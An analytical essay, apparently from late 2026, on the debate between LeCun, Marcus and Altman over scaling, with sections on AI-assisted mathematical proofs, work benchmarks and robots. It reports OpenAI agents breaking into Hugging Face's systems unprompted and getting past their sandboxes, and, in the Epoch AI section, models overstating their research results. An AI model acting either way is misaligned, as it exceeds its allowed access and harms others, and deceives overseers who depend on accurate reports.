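| 9 July 2026 | Lead to real intelligence | Very hard |

LeCun made the 2025 statement to the news agency AFP, and Fortune (2025) published it. The July post looks like a more exact statement of the same view, not a retreat. He had already explained to Lex Fridman and Manyika why words, programs and proofs suit language models, so he did not invent his exceptions to explain away the geometry result.

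His position has narrowed since 2022, however. The prediction about the table concerned what a model could learn from text and then say in words. He now makes an exception for human language, so the July version of his claim no longer covers that case. Narrowing a claim after a failed prediction is reasonable, but it would be easier to credit him for it if he had said that the earlier claim was wrong.

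The July wording still goes too far if taken literally, because sound and images are continuous signals, and generative models already transcribe speech and produce convincing video. He presumably means that models can't predict such signals well enough to act on them, which is much more plausible given how badly the video generator Cosmos controlled a robot arm. The exceptions also cover much desk work, since so much of it consists of language, code or mathematics. Language models could therefore transform that work without contradicting the July post.

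LeCun called Amodei "deluded" in an October interview, but he was not answering Amodei about scaling. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), the remark follows a discussion of Amodei's ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members worry a great deal about the risks of AI. LeCun also criticized Amodei and Altman for saying that AI could kill everyone, calling such statements "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

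One part of the interview does bear on what language models can do. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents, and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He may be right about who was responsible, but breaking into another company's computers takes many steps, and an agent has to anticipate what its commands will do. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions", unless he makes an exception for computers there too.

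LeCun told Forlini that believers in effective altruism at AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia". Altman had said that skeptics can't let go of an identity. Both were explaining why others disagree with them, and neither explanation is evidence about the technology.

### Marcus and the other skeptics

Gary Marcus had in effect answered Altman's charge before the video appeared. When Altman said in February that there was probably another architecture to find, Marcus argued that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling. He cited Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of Meta's latest model. He also listed Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun as people who no longer believed in pure scaling, and thought the heads of Microsoft and Google had hinted at doubts.

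Marcus's list is fair evidence that scaling's doubters aren't all cranks and bitter rivals, especially since Sutskever helped start the scaling approach. But Marcus counts several different things as doubt. Musk was talking about how his company was organized or built, and a company can delay a model for many reasons. Hassabis and Sutskever expect scaling to keep helping but think something else is also needed, and Altman came close to saying the same in February.

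The skeptics have never been one camp, either. In a 2025 essay for Fortune, Marcus recalled that almost all of deep learning's elite had fought back when he questioned scaling in 2022. He named Altman, Musk and LeCun among those who had publicly ridiculed him. LeCun, whose views prompted Altman's complaint about skeptics, had thus mocked one of the best-known skeptics four years earlier, so it is hard to describe the two as part of a generation that agreed on what scaling could not do.

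### If a new method is needed, how much time does that buy?

Scott Alexander, who debated Marcus in 2022, considers whether human-level AI is far away if the skeptics are right that it requires a method nobody has found. His essay on Astral Codex Ten is titled *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. According to readers in the comments, he argues that AI companies are scaling for now because it works, but that if it stopped working, they would all turn to research at once and, with so much talent and computing power, would probably find the new method.

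Recent history partly supports this. When larger pre-training runs disappointed, the laboratories quickly moved money into reinforcement learning and longer answers, and progress continued. But researchers had known about reinforcement learning for decades, and spending expands the use of a known method much more reliably than it produces a discovery. LeCun published his design in 2022, and four years later its planning at several levels of detail worked only in simulation, although far more money might have sped up the work.

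Alexander's argument also partly supports critics such as Chollet. If companies will search seriously for a new method only when scaling stops producing gains, they are presumably searching less now than they could. The success of language models may therefore be delaying the next method, even if only briefly.

The best objection in the discussion concerns continual learning, in which a system keeps changing its parameters as it gains experience. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release, so it can use notes and documents but does not learn a job the way a new employee does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that imitating people's text can't produce continual learning, and one reader quotes him as doubting that later training could add it.

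Another reader considers a system that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. Where a person might need to see a task five or ten times, the system would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, and few employers would put up with that. This is a good reason to think a crude version of continual learning would not be enough, but it doesn't show that a good version is many years away. Companies that replace their models every few months also have little reason to perfect continual learning yet.

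### Altman's admission in August

On 23 August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra in an interview that he had been wrong about how fast AI would change the economy. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry quickly, but customers kept buying from the same companies and people kept working in familiar ways. He said that everyone's timetables had been too aggressive, and that he was partly glad, because a slower change would be smoother. The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a translation, *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) (roughly, "we overestimated how fast AI would change the world").

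He used himself as an example. He has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can also do a lot of routine computer work, but he still clicks through his email, copies text between chat programs and keeps to-do lists, much as he has for 20 years.

Altman had already softened a related forecast in the same Stanford talk in which he criticized others for clinging to their predictions. According to 李, he told the class he had become less pessimistic about jobs in the short term because the disruption might be smaller than he had first thought.

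Altman's August admission shows that a believer in scaling can also be overconfident, even about a subject he knows unusually well from years of investing in software start-ups. It also counts in his favor, because he publicly said he had been wrong, which he says people fail to do when they have built an identity on a prediction.

Altman mostly blames habit and inertia, an explanation that hardly requires him to change his view of the models. The models of 2023 to 2025 may instead have made too many mistakes for companies to rely on them, which is roughly what LeCun and Marcus would say. Altman partly allows for this. He told Senra that AI products had not yet had their "iPhone moment" and that he now feels limited by how little a model knows about him and his work.

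New companies have no old suppliers or habits, so they can help tell the two explanations apart. If inertia is the main obstacle, they should be able to hand most of their work to AI while older firms lag behind, but if it is unreliability, they should struggle too. Altman told the Stanford class that a start-up can now affordably buy the tokens to do what once took 100 excellent engineers, which commits him to the first prediction.

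In the interview, Altman also recalls that when he was a student, around 2005, a professor told him that deep learning was the one thing researchers were sure did not work, and that pursuing it was a reliable way to ruin a career. He believed this and went into start-ups. This is an example of an expert's certainty turning someone away from the field, but the professor was dismissing neural networks altogether, and LeCun was defending them at the time. Altman says that leading figures later criticized OpenAI for pursuing AGI, and again for betting on language models. According to 虎嗅网, he did not name them.

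Elsewhere in the interview, Altman compared research to venture capital, where the best investment can be worth more than all the others combined. If research works the same way, most unconventional ideas will achieve little, and a scientist who doubts each of them will usually be right. The doubters' mistake about scaling had serious consequences, but Altman's comparison implies that sensible people should expect to make such mistakes occasionally.

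## June to December 2026: results in mathematics, office work and robotics

In the months after the talk, new evidence appeared on Altman's claim about new knowledge and on his two concessions, about long tasks and robotics. The results in mathematics went far beyond the one he had cited.

### Navier–Stokes

Larger mathematical results soon followed the unit distance result of May. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a bigger result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time.

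Rearranged, the main equation gives the outside force f on the fluid:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure divided by its density, and ν its viscosity, or internal friction. The official problem allows an outside force f, as long as f is smooth. OpenAI's system therefore had to find a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so exactly that f stays smooth. It found a vortex that spirals inward and speeds up as it stretches into a thin thread, while its total energy stays finite.

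OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of agents that used an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, took another 17 hours to produce a version in Lean. Work on this problem used about 130 billion tokens, roughly a million novels' worth. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

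The work OpenAI credits to its staff is closer to a manager's than a mathematician's. The staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to find a breakdown. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids with no viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other famous problems and showed them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on. This history supports both sides of the argument about dividing up computing power. OpenAI succeeded by concentrating on one problem, but it learned which one from a side project that needed only about 100 agents.

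The strategy also came from earlier work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built singular flows from an infinite sequence of layers, none of which was singular by itself. The force needed to drive the combined flow was not smooth, so they did not solve the prize problem. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's result relied heavily on their work.

So did the work of a rival team, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved several related problems with help from AI models. A rumor about their progress had prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November the two announced a stronger Navier–Stokes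 result than OpenAI's.

### October's 722 manuscripts

In May, Marcus had complained that OpenAI reported successes without the number of attempts. A rough count of attempts became available in October. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

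The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. In May, Google DeepMind's agent had solved about 2.5% of the open Erdős problems it tried, though the problems were different and progress is a looser standard than a solution.

People did much less here than in the Navier–Stokes effort. They supplied the problems and prompts, and in most cases the model then worked without further guidance. OpenAI put no human names on the papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a spokesperson asked about one of them said it was the work of everyone at the company. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, by the count in the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

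### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. This limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for estimating that number can be off by at most about 1.1 million.

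On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, or about 250,000 pages (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

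A day after the release, volunteers certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

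*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a short note in which Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the direction. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a corresponding situation in the real problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

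His example involves a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for an easier version of the problem. The method limits how many points of some kind can exist by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. If it vanishes m times at each point, there are at most d/m points, so a high multiplicity m gives a tight limit.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times over. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of √X links, where X is the length of the sum over primes they were studying, so a sum up to a trillion would use a million links. Alpöge expected this to astonish his colleagues.

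The timeline in the note starts on 6 October, with a result from OpenAI's mass release, and ends on 16 November, so the final stage took less than six weeks. Almost nobody had expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2035.

Such forecasts fit Altman's view that experts underestimate these systems. But he complained about certainty, and the 2050 date was only a guess that did not stop Alpöge.

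### Human guidance, and a proof nobody can read

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to how people were interpreting it. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone and needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI well.

The evidence mostly supports him on this. Quanta Magazine also wrote that the proof seems to have needed its human guide, unlike other recent AI results. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, though it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The comparison is rough and can't show how much Alpöge added, because the November version may have been stronger.

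However, Marcus's point does not apply to the other two cases. OpenAI's staff steered their agents toward Navier–Stokes, but nobody led them through the mathematics as Alpöge did, and most of the October problems took a single prompt.

He also argued that the success depended on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business, and compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much else. The argument about Lean and Mathlib is strong, and LeCun makes much the same distinction. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because that machine could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and do paid freelance work.

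Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a more philosophical objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can understand them and share the ideas in them. A reader can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone else, but nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code. The note hardly helps, since one expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person".

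If they are right, mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. That is a real loss, though it may be temporary, because Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. The proof still adds to mathematical knowledge. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Their conclusions now hold, whether or not anyone understands the code. The objection applies much less to Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI published a written proof alongside the Lean version.

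Altman's claim that language models can produce new knowledge no longer depends on the unit distance result. The proofs' implications for scaling are harder to judge because, as in May, the companies have not published their models' size or training compute. The only clearly visible scaling is in test-time compute, which OpenAI used in enormous quantities for Navier–Stokes.

The results are further evidence against LeCun's argument that errors accumulate with every token, since the checkers would have rejected the proof if any step in its 17 million lines were invalid. He could fairly reply that 10,000 agents comparing approaches are not a "pure LLM". The results don't affect his claims about the physical world, and he had already made an exception for mathematics in his July post.

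### Freelance projects and research

Williams raised the possibility that AI models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The best evidence on ordinary paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the index measures how often reviewers judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

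That is a huge improvement in 13 months, and it is hard to reconcile with Marcus's suggestion that these abilities are limited to mathematics. But even the best model fell short on most of the projects, and a client would have to inspect every result to find the good ones. If successes were independent, the model would succeed on three projects in a row only about 7% of the time.

Epoch AI tested judgment more directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

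On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters a great deal on a long task, because a system that can't recognize better work can't improve its draft, however much computation it has. In mathematics, the Lean proof checker makes up for this weakness.

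An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results did not test invention.

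### The AI research intern

These studies help with a goal Altman mentioned in the Stanford talk, to have an AI research intern by September 2026. "Intern" is vague, but an intern usually takes a question from someone senior, runs the experiments and reports honestly on what they show.

OpenAI did not mention the goal when it announced the Navier–Stokes proof that September. By then, its agents had gone far beyond anything an intern could do in mathematics. AI research is different because it depends on experiments, and no program can certify what those experiments mean. Sol's 15% is not a clear failure, since matching a recent human invention is a lot to ask of an intern, but exaggerating the results would be a failure in any intern. Epoch AI also tested publicly available models, while OpenAI had a much stronger one in training.

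The fairest reading is that OpenAI met the goal for mathematics and has not publicly shown that it met it for AI research.

Altman's concession about long tasks has therefore held up, but the gap is closing quickly, as his forecast implied. LeCun's June claim that there will be no general, reliable agents without world models has also held up so far, because none of these systems is reliable enough. It is less clear that they are unreliable because they lack world models. Sticking with a first attempt does resemble the lack of search that LeCun complains about, but missing the key finding in a set of results looks more like poor judgment than an inability to predict what an action will do.

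### Robots

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot and gave them ten tasks. It reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not built for robots, did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Like most leading language models, Astra also accepts images, which an added component turns into numbers that the network can process along with text.

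Google DeepMind has gone further in adapting a language model. It built its first Gemini Robotics models in 2025 by training Gemini, which handles text and images, to output robot movements too. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), announced on 10 November, describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time.

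These systems count, by a broad definition, as language models with cameras and movement data added, though LeCun would presumably disagree. Their design doesn't require a separate world model like JEPA's, but a network may still learn to predict some effects of its movements.

A success rate of 96% on a real production line is much higher than the 27% that the largest JEPA robot model achieved at picking up and placing objects, but the robots and tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Packing car parts is also repetitive work in a controlled place. With a 96% success rate, a line handling 1,000 parts a shift would leave someone to deal with about 40 failures. The simulated humanoid had more varied work and failed 39% of the time.

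A test of perception suggests that robots still struggle partly because models don't perceive things consistently enough. A robot that repeats the same movement all day has to be right every time. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

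Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with questions about text. Because the test began with known failures, that share probably exaggerates how much worse models are at seeing than at reading. The weak effect of reasoning is more significant, because it means that test-time compute, the kind of scaling that worked so well in mathematics, does much less for a model that has misread a picture.

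This supports LeCun's view that models built around language have particular trouble with continuous signals. The robot results are further evidence against the literal wording of his July post about such signals. They also weaken Altman's concession that robotics will need world models, at least if he meant a separate component. A language model trained to move a robot may be enough for routine factory work. Neither trial tested such a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, where LeCun expects the lack of a world model to matter most.
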